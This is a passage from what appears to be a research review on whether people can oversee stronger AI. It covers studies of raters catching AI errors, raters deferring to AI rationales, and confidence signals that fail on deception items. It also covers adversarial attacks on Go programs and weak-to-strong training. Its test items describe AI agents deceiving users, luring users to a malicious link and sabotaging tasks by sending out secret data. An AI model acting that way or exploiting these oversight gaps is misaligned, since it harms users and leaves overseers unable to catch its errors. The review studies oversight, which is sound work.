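The cultural questions raise the same doubt. Each one lists several statements to mark as true or false, and in 1,141 of 1,227 questions exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Those 96 items make up nearly a fifth of all the errors that people could have corrected in the study. Telling the model that usually only one statement is true might have fixed many of them. The corrections still have value, because someone has to notice that the model is marking too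 many statements as true. But a developer who notices this once can change the prompt, and then doesn't need a person to check every item.

### Why assisted raters caught fewer errors

People who can correct some of the AI's errors might find more if they see its work. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of showing it to them. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

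Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. It barely changed because two large effects nearly cancelled out. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees with candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time, down from 36.7% without help. On items that Sonnet got right, they improved by 7.3 points. The smaller questions had a similar effect relative to Gemini, with accuracy on the items it got wrong falling from 36.2% to 21.8%. Assisted people answered more like the AI, which raised their scores where it was right but removed much of their ability to correct its errors.

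The researchers had tried to prevent this by putting the candidate answers in random order and not telling raters which one Sonnet favoured or how confident it was. This didn't help much. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. The rationales may be the reason. In one case, the trading agent openly mentioned the insider tip in its report, and all three unassisted raters correctly called the report honest. All three assisted raters called it deceptive after reading a rationale for that answer, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

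Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions that the cultural questions were broken into, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to answer. Raters were therefore mostly reviewing an AI's work, which the method was meant to avoid by leaving the difficult parts to people.

Xu and colleagues found a stranger failure with a similar method. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, a tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten smaller questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Among the low-confidence items the researchers tested it on, the method got every deception item wrong. It helped on questions that required several facts, because people could look up each one separately.

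The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may not be an exact measure of the harm. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could on the factual and cultural questions, so some of the bad advice came from a worse-informed version of the AI. In Xu and colleagues' study, raters shown candidate answers did 5.3 points better where the AI was wrong, which was not statistically significant, and 17.4 points better where it was right. It is therefore uncertain whether showing answers reduces the number of corrections, but it did not clearly increase them in either study.

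Older research on people working with AI found something similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The effect depended on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combinations in this study gained 0.46 over the better party when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people, which will mostly be the case in oversight of advanced AI.

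Most of these experiments used AI from before the current generation of chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023. It also notes that the loss was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while human-AI combinations gained on tasks where people created content. But newer studies have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the meta-analysis, puts the average at −0.35 across 171 results. People with AI still did much better than people alone.

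The experiments may also have been unfair to people, because most gave them little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the original meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with losses when participants never learned whether they had been right, and with gains when they did. This compares different studies, so some other difference between them might explain the result. Feedback is also hard to provide when nobody knows the correct answers.

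### Why automatic selection captured so little

People can correct an AI's errors with AI assistance, or they can answer the question alone and a program can then choose between their answer and the AI's. The second approach keeps the AI from influencing human judgement, but the program needs some indication of which answer is right.

The usual way to tell when an AI is wrong is by its confidence, which works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Shi and colleagues' data, AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within human committees. These signals are weak, so a program that compares two of them will often override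 a correct answer.

Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, selecting between the two sources was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source throughout. This was true even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results. Selection did slightly better for unassisted committees paired with Sonnet, raising accuracy over all test items together from 67.0% to about 68%. Perfect selection would have given 79.1%.

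Some of the rules barely chose between human and AI answers. One, trained on past results, chose Gemini's answer on every item and so missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Others failed because the AI was consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in every attempt on 39 items where people were right, so a rule based on consistency could not detect those errors.

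Shi and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored confidence and sorted questions by kind. A language model sent a question to people if it matched one of the strengths that Xu and colleagues had described, such as noticing social manipulation. This should have worked if people had stable advantages at recognisable kinds of task. It did about a point worse than the AI alone, not a significant difference, helping on one deception dataset and hurting on the cultural questions. Descriptions of people's strengths are apparently not enough to predict where people will be right, at least when they are taken from a few dozen examples on other datasets.

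Selection worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI's confidence was a much better guide to when it might be wrong. They had trained the AI for one task and measured its confidence over dozens of runs, and its accuracy fell to 60.5% on the sentences where those runs disagreed most. In the later studies, too, selection did best on fact-finding, which supplied three of the four extra items in Xu and colleagues' test. On questions about facts in Shi and colleagues' study, individual raters scored 71.2% and Sonnet 81.2%, but together they reached 85.8%. People added nothing to Gemini, which already scored 89.2%.

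On deception, by contrast, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence across their three datasets, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Adjusting the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. An AI may be just as confident when it overlooks a deception as when it correctly finds none. In the later study, three different selection rules all missed the same 59% of possible human corrections on the robot and deception tasks, but only 3–4% on the other datasets. This is a serious problem because catching deceptive or dangerous behaviour is a large part of the purpose of oversight.

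### How far the numbers carry

These studies show that people can correct some of the AI's errors, but the percentages are not estimates of how often they could do so in ordinary use. To leave room for improvement, Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They reviewed more than forty candidates and most often rejected one because models were already too good at it. One rejected task was finding hidden backdoors in code. The screening model scored 95.8% on it, which left people at most 4.2% of its answers to correct. Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA out of their combination tests for the same reason.

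Some of the AI's apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be right, and Sonnet disagreed with the key on 34.7% of items. If 10% of the labels were wrong and Sonnet was right on all of those items, more than a quarter of its apparent errors would be errors in the key. A person who made the same mistake as the key would then count as having corrected the AI. This is the worst case, and the true share is probably much smaller. But the researchers did find a SHADE-Arena transcript that was labelled innocent, apparently because the sabotage had not fully succeeded, even though the AI agent had sent out secret data.

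The dataset of preferred replies is a real example of the coin-flip problem described earlier. Raters had to guess which of two replies a particular user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. Committees were right on 46.1% of the test items and Sonnet on 53.4%, both close to chance. This dataset still had the largest opportunity of the eight, at 17%, although replacing the committees' answers with coin flips would have given about 23%.

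The similarity of the errors is more informative. Shi and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between people and the models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Human committees and Gemini are easy to compare as partners for Sonnet because their accuracy on the test items is almost the same (64.6% and 64.9%). If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, either could have corrected Sonnet on about 21% of items. The committees could actually correct it on about 12% and Gemini on about 8%.

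Other research confirms that leading models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither figure measures how similar people's errors are to models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

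The gap between 0.41 and 0.60 may exaggerate how much people differ from models, because inconsistent answers lower a correlation. Someone who sometimes misreads a question or clicks the wrong button will make mistakes unrelated to the AI's. Each human answer came from three crowd workers who may have disagreed, while each model answer came from five attempts by one model. Having a second group of workers rate the same items would show how much of the difference is noise. Lopsided results such as 48 to 2 on unsafe robot tasks are hard to explain by noise, so at least some of the difference is real.

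These studies may also understate what people can do, since none of them tested experts. Crowd workers scored 44.3% on graduate-level science questions, and chemists or physicists would presumably do better in their own fields and make different mistakes. Some evidence comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either professionals or models alone because the two made systematically different errors. Combining diagnoses also avoids having to decide whom to trust on each case. But this only works if the members' errors cancel out, and a doctor reading a medical case is in a much stronger position than someone overseeing an AI that surpasses every expert.

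### People beside a small model

Sonnet and Gemini are both leading models, so comparing people with them doesn't show how people compare with the small models that take the human supervisor's place in weak-to-strong experiments. A small model's errors could be more or less similar to the large model's than Gemini's are to Sonnet's.

As a rough comparison, the small supervisors in the experiments by Goel and colleagues had only about a quarter of the opportunity they would have had if errors were unrelated, Gemini had a little over a third with Sonnet, and human committees had a little over half. This ordering is consistent with people being the most independent supervisors and small models the least. But the tasks differed, and Goel and colleagues had trained their small supervisors on correct answers to the task, while the crowd workers had no such training.

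Small models seem to share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 after allowing for a few extreme items, which limited the benefit of averaging several models. For supervision, though, the relevant comparison is between a small model and a large one.

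Only one study appears to have tested both people and a small model on the same items, though not to compare them. Shi and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, because some of their selection methods required reading a model's internal activations. The table shows accuracy on the test items. Sonnet's figures for two of the tasks are based on a few more items.

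| Task | People (committee) | Qwen3.5-9B | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies | 46.1% | 41.0% | 53.4% |
| Reasoning | 39.9% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.2% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| Facts to look up online | 80.4% | 7.9% | 81.2% |
| Deceptive messages | 46.9% | 36.9% | 46.6% |
| Fair and unfair distinctions between groups | 37.9% | 48.3% | 84.5% |
| Unsafe robot tasks | 84.7% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
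| Sabotage by an AI agent | 61.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

The small model, Qwen, scored below Sonnet on every task, as a uniformly weaker supervisor should. People, by contrast, did better than Sonnet on unsafe robot tasks, about the same on deceptive messages, and far worse on distinctions between groups. The difference on facts to look up is misleading because Sonnet could search the web and Qwen most likely had to answer from memory. Without that task, people scored about 63% and Qwen about 56%.

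This fits the idea that people have uneven strengths and small models do not. However, accuracy by task can't show which individual errors each would correct. That would require counting the items that Sonnet got wrong and the small model got right, then comparing their share with the 12% of items on which people could correct Sonnet. No one seems to have published such a count, though it would need no new human ratings because the answers from people, Sonnet and the small model already exist.

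One result should make us cautious about guessing what the count would be. Shi and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B on items from the earlier study, including Hidden Agenda, the only task on which people had beaten GPT-5-mini. The small model was right on 58 of 60 transcripts, compared with 49 for GPT-5-mini and 50 for the human majority. If these were the same 60 transcripts, the small model must have been right on at least nine of the eleven that GPT-5-mini got wrong, which would make another AI the best available corrector.

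This is hard to interpret because Qwen and GPT-5-mini come from different developers, unlike the pairs in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, and OpenAI has not said how large GPT-5-mini is. A model may also have learned to recognise the innocent transcripts by their style rather than by the absence of manipulation, since Xu and colleagues made them by cutting real conversations short and having GPT-4o-mini write the rest.

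## Whether human strengths last as AI improves

If AI overtakes people at every kind of task, people will be in much the same position as the small model in a weak-to-strong experiment, and results from small models will be more informative about human oversight. If people keep real strengths, the small model will remain a poor stand-in for them. The studies that had people and AI answer the same questions can't show which of these is happening, because each tested the models of its time on a different set of questions.

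### Human leads that have closed

AI has been catching up fastest in software. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

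Tasks that researchers chose because people outperformed AI test more directly whether human strengths last. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* listed ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, among the areas where people retain the advantage, and put the best AI score at 4.9%. That figure was already out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winner of the 2025 competition had scored 24.03% and that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

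AI closed the gap with humans even faster on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, which the player has to work out by trying things. Scores compare the number of actions an AI needs with a human baseline, which counts as 100%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score for a frontier model as 0.51% at the launch in March and 7.78% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

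Some of the human lead came from how the test was set up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an older model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. GPT-6 Astra also needed this kind of help to reach 99.9%. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best standard score in December was 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, so people still lead there. But people playing the game can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and an AI at work can be set up to do the same.

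### Human leads that remain

People still have their clearest leads in vision and spatial reasoning. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, built 125 puzzles that players solve by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as getting a sofa around a corridor corner. People solved 94.1% of them, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, solved 74.1%.

| Kind of puzzle | People | GPT-6 Astra |
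|---|---|---|
| Reading the layout of a scene | 97.3% | 72.0% |
| Rotating, folding or cutting objects mentally | 92.0% | 85.3% |
| Moving objects, with feedback after each action | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| Planning several steps ahead | 93.3% | 76.0% |
| Following movement over time | 94.7% | 52.0% |

The gap ranges from about 7 points to more than 40 within a single test, which shows how uneven the profile is. Most of the strongest models' failures came from misreading the screen, even when it showed the result of their own last action. The paper is dated 20 November but does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

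The same study also gives a reason to doubt that this lead will last. Each puzzle is a program that can generate endless new versions and check solutions. When Ding and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 55,000 solved examples, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, a leading open model. It also improved on seven other benchmarks, including one that uses videos of real rooms. So once researchers can describe a human strength precisely enough to generate and check examples of it, they can train a model to narrow the gap.

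*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 2,876 questions about images, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered only 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three attempts. On counting questions it scored 27.5%, up from 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that AI models had mastered. The result therefore shows that the best models still fail many simple visual questions, but not how often such questions come up.

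An even larger human lead may already be out of date. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) found that three people averaged 96.1% on tasks like tracing a rope through a tangle, while the best model scored 10.6%. AI agents that could write their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. None of the models tested is current, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 shows that a July score may be a poor guide to performance in December.

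These strengths would help someone overseeing a household robot or an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, but they are much less useful for judging whether a long program is safe or a research argument is sound. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the second kind of work. Two people and an AI agent each attempted tasks such as building a system for a simulated business client. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead across all of them. Taking the better of two attempts also favours the people, and because they could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, the comparison can't separate their contribution from the assistant's.

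### Whether AI will stay uneven

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on technology policy at Georgetown, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI capabilities will remain extremely uneven. Her audience mostly expected very powerful AI quite soon. Durner's response, *AI Jaggedness vs Transition Turbulence*, highlighted her point that progress tends to come in thresholds and sudden changes rather than smoothly.

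AI may improve unevenly, partly because developers can train it more easily on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

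This should favour human overseers, since oversight matters most where no automatic check exists. But if nobody can check the answers, it is hard to show that people's are better than the AI's. People may keep a lead on such tasks for longer without being able to prove it, or lose it without noticing. Even where answers can be checked, measuring human performance is becoming very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

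Human strengths could disappear even if AI abilities stay uneven. An AI could be vastly better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at planning a wedding, with no weakness for a person to make up for. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the AI's weakest abilities are still below human level. If progress also comes in sudden jumps, as Toner expects, people might always be better at something without any particular strength lasting long enough to build an oversight method around it.

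New tests on which people outperform AI are also weak evidence that human strengths will last, because researchers look for such tests on purpose and replace them when AI catches up. ARC Prize, for example, plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, this time aimed at tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Researchers could keep finding such tests until people had hardly any advantages left. The difficulty of finding new tests would be better evidence, but benchmark papers rarely report how many ideas researchers discarded.

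### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

The best evidence for lasting human strengths comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Programs have been far better at Go than the best professionals for years. If superhuman ability removed every weakness that a person could exploit, these programs should have none left.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

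The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the whole group. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human. When KataGo was allowed to examine ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat.

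One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer. This researcher won over 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur.

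Repairs have helped only in part. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including positions from the ring attack in its training. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training against the repaired program it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair:

- More training on ring positions. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo. Another beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.
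- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but lost 42% of games to the last one.
- A different type of neural network. The researchers trained a new program of top human strength, and a version of the ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary that won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But a human expert could still carry out several of the new attacks, and people could defend against the variations that beat the repaired programs almost as easily as against the original attack.

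The implications for oversight are less clear, because people did not find the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. The search that found it took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, and it required playing as many games as needed against a copy of KataGo and scoring each one automatically. Before that, someone watching KataGo play could not have known which moves to question. The share of moves they could have corrected must have been tiny, and overruling KataGo on instinct would have made its play worse. Once the weakness was known, anyone who had learned the pattern could watch for it.

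The adversary was also an AI, and one that loses to amateurs. It found a serious fault in a superhuman program because it was trained specifically to find such faults. The small models in weak-to-strong experiments cannot search for faults, since they only label questions that someone else has chosen. Some of the apparent human advantage over small models may therefore come from being able to probe the stronger system, which a small model could also do.

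Go programs may be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because they learn by playing against themselves, which gives them little experience of opponents who play differently. Language models learn in other ways and might not have these weaknesses. On the other hand, it should be easier to make AI reliable in Go than in most areas, because an attacker is limited to legal moves and the programs are so much better than people.

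The Go results seem to conflict with those of Ding and colleagues, whose training carried over to benchmarks the model had never seen. The results probably differ because benchmark questions are written without regard to how a particular model fails, whereas an adversary looks for those failures. If so, a model can catch up with people on average scores and still have weaknesses that an adversary can find. This is also why people can disagree about whether AI has surpassed humans at Go. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it probably hasn't, since strong human players can beat the best programs. Professionals are weaker than KataGo on average, but not in every position.

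### Authority over goals

People's authority over what they want does not depend on being better than AI at anything, so it is the human advantage least threatened by AI progress. But each person has this authority only over their own wishes, while RLHF often relies on hired raters to judge what somebody else would want. The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues were close to chance at this. An AI that knows a user well could easily become a better judge of that user's wishes than any rater.

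AI might even become better than its users at predicting what they will think later. Suppose someone asks an AI to help them find a large house in the country, and the AI correctly predicts that they will be lonely there and regret the move within a year. The person would be wise to listen. But if they understand the prediction and still want the house, the AI's greater ability doesn't entitle it to overrule them. People keep the authority to make such decisions however capable AI becomes, provided that the AI still acts on what they decide.

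People can also know what they want without being able to tell whether they have got it. The manager of a clinic, for example, may want booking software that never shows one patient's records to another. Nobody is better placed than the manager to say that this matters, but the AI that wrote the software's million lines of code probably has more information about whether they achieve it. The manager might not find out until a patient complains.

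How much human judgement can help in such cases depends on whether someone can turn the question into one a person can answer. Go gives some grounds for optimism. Thousands of players failed to discover the ring attack, but an expert could understand it from the game records, and novices can learn to defend against it. People can evidently recognise some faults they would never have found. Similarly, a search program might find an input that makes the clinic's software reveal the wrong record, and the manager could see that this is bad without knowing how to program.

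The case against is that Go makes the final check unusually easy. Every game ends with a winner, so both the search program and the people studying its games knew when an attack had worked. There may be no comparable signal for a subtle flaw in a research plan, or for damage that appears only years later. Asking the AI is not a dependable substitute, because even a perfectly honest AI can be wrong. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win games it went on to lose. If a search turns up nothing, the manager can't tell whether the software is safe or the search was too weak.

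### How long overseers could rely on each strength

Human authority over goals should last indefinitely, but an overseer can use it only to decide what the AI should aim for and to judge results they can understand. To check anything else, the overseer needs one of the other two advantages, which are having greater skill than the AI and making different errors from it.

Human overseers shouldn't assume they are still better than AI at a particular kind of task if they haven't tested this in the last few months. The human lead on ARC-AGI-3 fell from over 90 points to almost nothing between July and September 2026, at least against an AI that could keep its reasoning. At the end of 2026, there is good evidence of a human lead in some visual and spatial tasks, but much less evidence of one in the reading and reasoning that most oversight requires. Overseers should repeat the comparison for each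 new model, giving it the tools and memory it would have in actual use.

People could still be useful overseers after they no longer outperform AI in any area, because they make different errors from it, but there will be fewer errors for them to correct. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted groups of raters caught a little over a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors. If an AI were wrong on only 5% of items and people caught the same proportion of its errors, they would correct less than 2% of all items. Overseers would have to judge more than 50 items for each useful correction, without knowing in advance which item needed it.

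The proportion of AI errors that people catch may change as AI improves. It would fall if the remaining errors were on questions that are hard for everyone, and rise if they were more like KataGo's, which a novice could avoid. Because human ability changes far more slowly than AI, researchers could check this fairly easily by running each new model on the items from Shi and colleagues' study to see whether people still catch a third of its errors, as long as the items have not leaked into the model's training data.

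## Which supervisor mistakes the stronger model learns

An AI that trains on people's judgements learns from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. The harm depends on how many are wrong and on whether the mistakes form a pattern the AI can learn, so two supervisors with the same accuracy can train very different AIs.

Suppose all questions are yes-or-no, 75% of the labels are correct, and the large model would reach 95% accuracy if it trained on correct labels. If the errors are scattered at random, about three in four labels are right within any group of similar questions. The large model can't predict the individual mistakes, so the rule that fits the labels best is the correct one. The model might reach 93%, which is a PGR of (93 − 75) / (95 − 75) = 0.9.

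Suppose instead that a quarter of the questions are about tax law, and the supervisor gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A student can fit the labels perfectly by giving the opposite of the correct answer on tax law and the correct answer on everything else. If it learns this rule, it will score 75% on new questions, for a PGR of 0. More labels would reinforce the wrong rule in this student, whereas they would help the first student average out the supervisor's mistakes.

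### Tests with planted errors

Real supervisors fall somewhere between these extremes. To test how much the pattern of errors matters, Burns and colleagues flipped some correct labels, always matching the small model's error rate. They flipped labels either at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. The students' results varied widely despite the equal error rates. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, students quickly learned them. The small model's real errors had an intermediate effect, and students often improved at first and then started to pick up the mistakes.

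Another test controlled how easily the student could copy its supervisor. The researchers gave the student all the numerical features that a language model had computed for a set of science questions, and gave the supervisor only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce any answer the supervisor gave, and it ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

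They also combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student got rid of the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, and performed about as well as the supervisor had before the noise was added. This result is probably the best guide to human labels, which also contain both kinds of error. Training should remove many of the random errors, such as those from a rater clicking the wrong button, but few of the repeated errors caused by a misconception that most raters share.

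In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every question and asked the student what it thought. The student could now reproduce the labels just by reading the question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the added term that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The labels were the same as before, and therefore just as accurate, so the whole fall came from making them easier to copy.

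### How much students copy small models

Students copy some errors even when nobody has made those errors easy to copy. One sign is high agreement between student and supervisor on new questions. If a supervisor is right on 75% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 85%, they must share mistakes on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that, with plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every type of task and for all sizes of model. The confidence term reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it had trained on.

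Students also copy more of the supervisor's mistakes as training continues. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. The student was learning habits of the supervisor that carried over to new questions, whereas overfitting normally comes from memorising examples seen repeatedly. With unlimited labels, plain training should in principle end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

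*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduced this in a small simulated network. With 75 labels, the student memorised them all and did about as well as its supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate while still disagreeing with many of the labels. Further training raised its agreement with the labels but lowered its true accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the strong model for too long on weak labels, based on mathematical bounds on the student's error.

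It is hard to know when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, but Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to find that moment. Stopping when the student did best on held-out weak labels captured only about a third of the benefit. Someone supervising a superhuman system would have no correct answers to consult, and the student's agreement with human labels would keep rising while its performance got worse.

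More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to learn those errors. If this trend continued, copying would become less of a problem as the gap in ability widened.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *weak to strong generalization*, gives a good reason to doubt that it will. It compares the student to a person learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, so they learn the material without the typos, but a powerful enough learner could model the typos too. The post also draws an analogy with emulators, programs that let a modern computer run old video games. An emulator needs a much more powerful machine than the original console to imitate it faithfully, and a student may similarly need to be far stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly.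 On this view, the students in the 2023 experiments were not yet strong enough. The post doesn't estimate where the trend would reverse.

### Imitation saliency

The textbook analogy also suggests why a stronger model could copy people's mistakes more easily than those of small models. A student can ignore typos because they look unlike anything the student expects. Human mistakes could be harder to ignore because they look like ordinary human writing, which language models learn from.

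Burns and colleagues called this difference imitation saliency. Suppose raters judge statements about the world, and most of them believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Two rules would fit most of their labels: "approve what is true" and "approve what people believe". Only the second also fits the labels where the raters are wrong. The saying appears many times in human text, along with corrections of it, so a model trained on that text may be able to follow either rule. Training to match the labels pushes it towards the second. Burns and colleagues called this outcome the human simulator, a name already in use.

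A model supervised by GPT-2 has no such ready-made rule, so it has to infer the pattern of GPT-2's mistakes from the labels alone. The LessWrong post adds that if much of a large model's pretraining text came from the small model that later supervises it, copying the small model should be easy, and weak-to-strong generalization could disappear. This is close to the normal situation with human supervisors, since people wrote much of the pretraining text.

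The test that put the supervisor's answer into the question made copying trivial, so it probably exaggerates the danger from human labels. A model can predict common misconceptions fairly well, but not everything a particular rater will say. The real effect should fall somewhere in the very wide range between the results of the ordinary experiments and a PGR of almost zero.

The right answer may still be present inside a student model that copies its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original large models. After the models had trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for models trained fully on correct labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answer easier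 to find inside the model, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. However, training the probe also required correct labels.

### Pretraining leakage

Pretraining leakage could help explain the stronger model's right answers, but not its wrong ones. If GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions much like those in the tests, a weak supervisor only had to steer it towards answers from that data. Superhuman abilities that come from other kinds of training, such as trial and error, could be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

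Some of the 2023 results fit this worry. Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples did about as well as full training on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science, so these models must already have had most of the relevant knowledge in an accessible form.

To check whether leakage explained everything, the researchers ran an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students used DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels identifying their contents.

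| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Better DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

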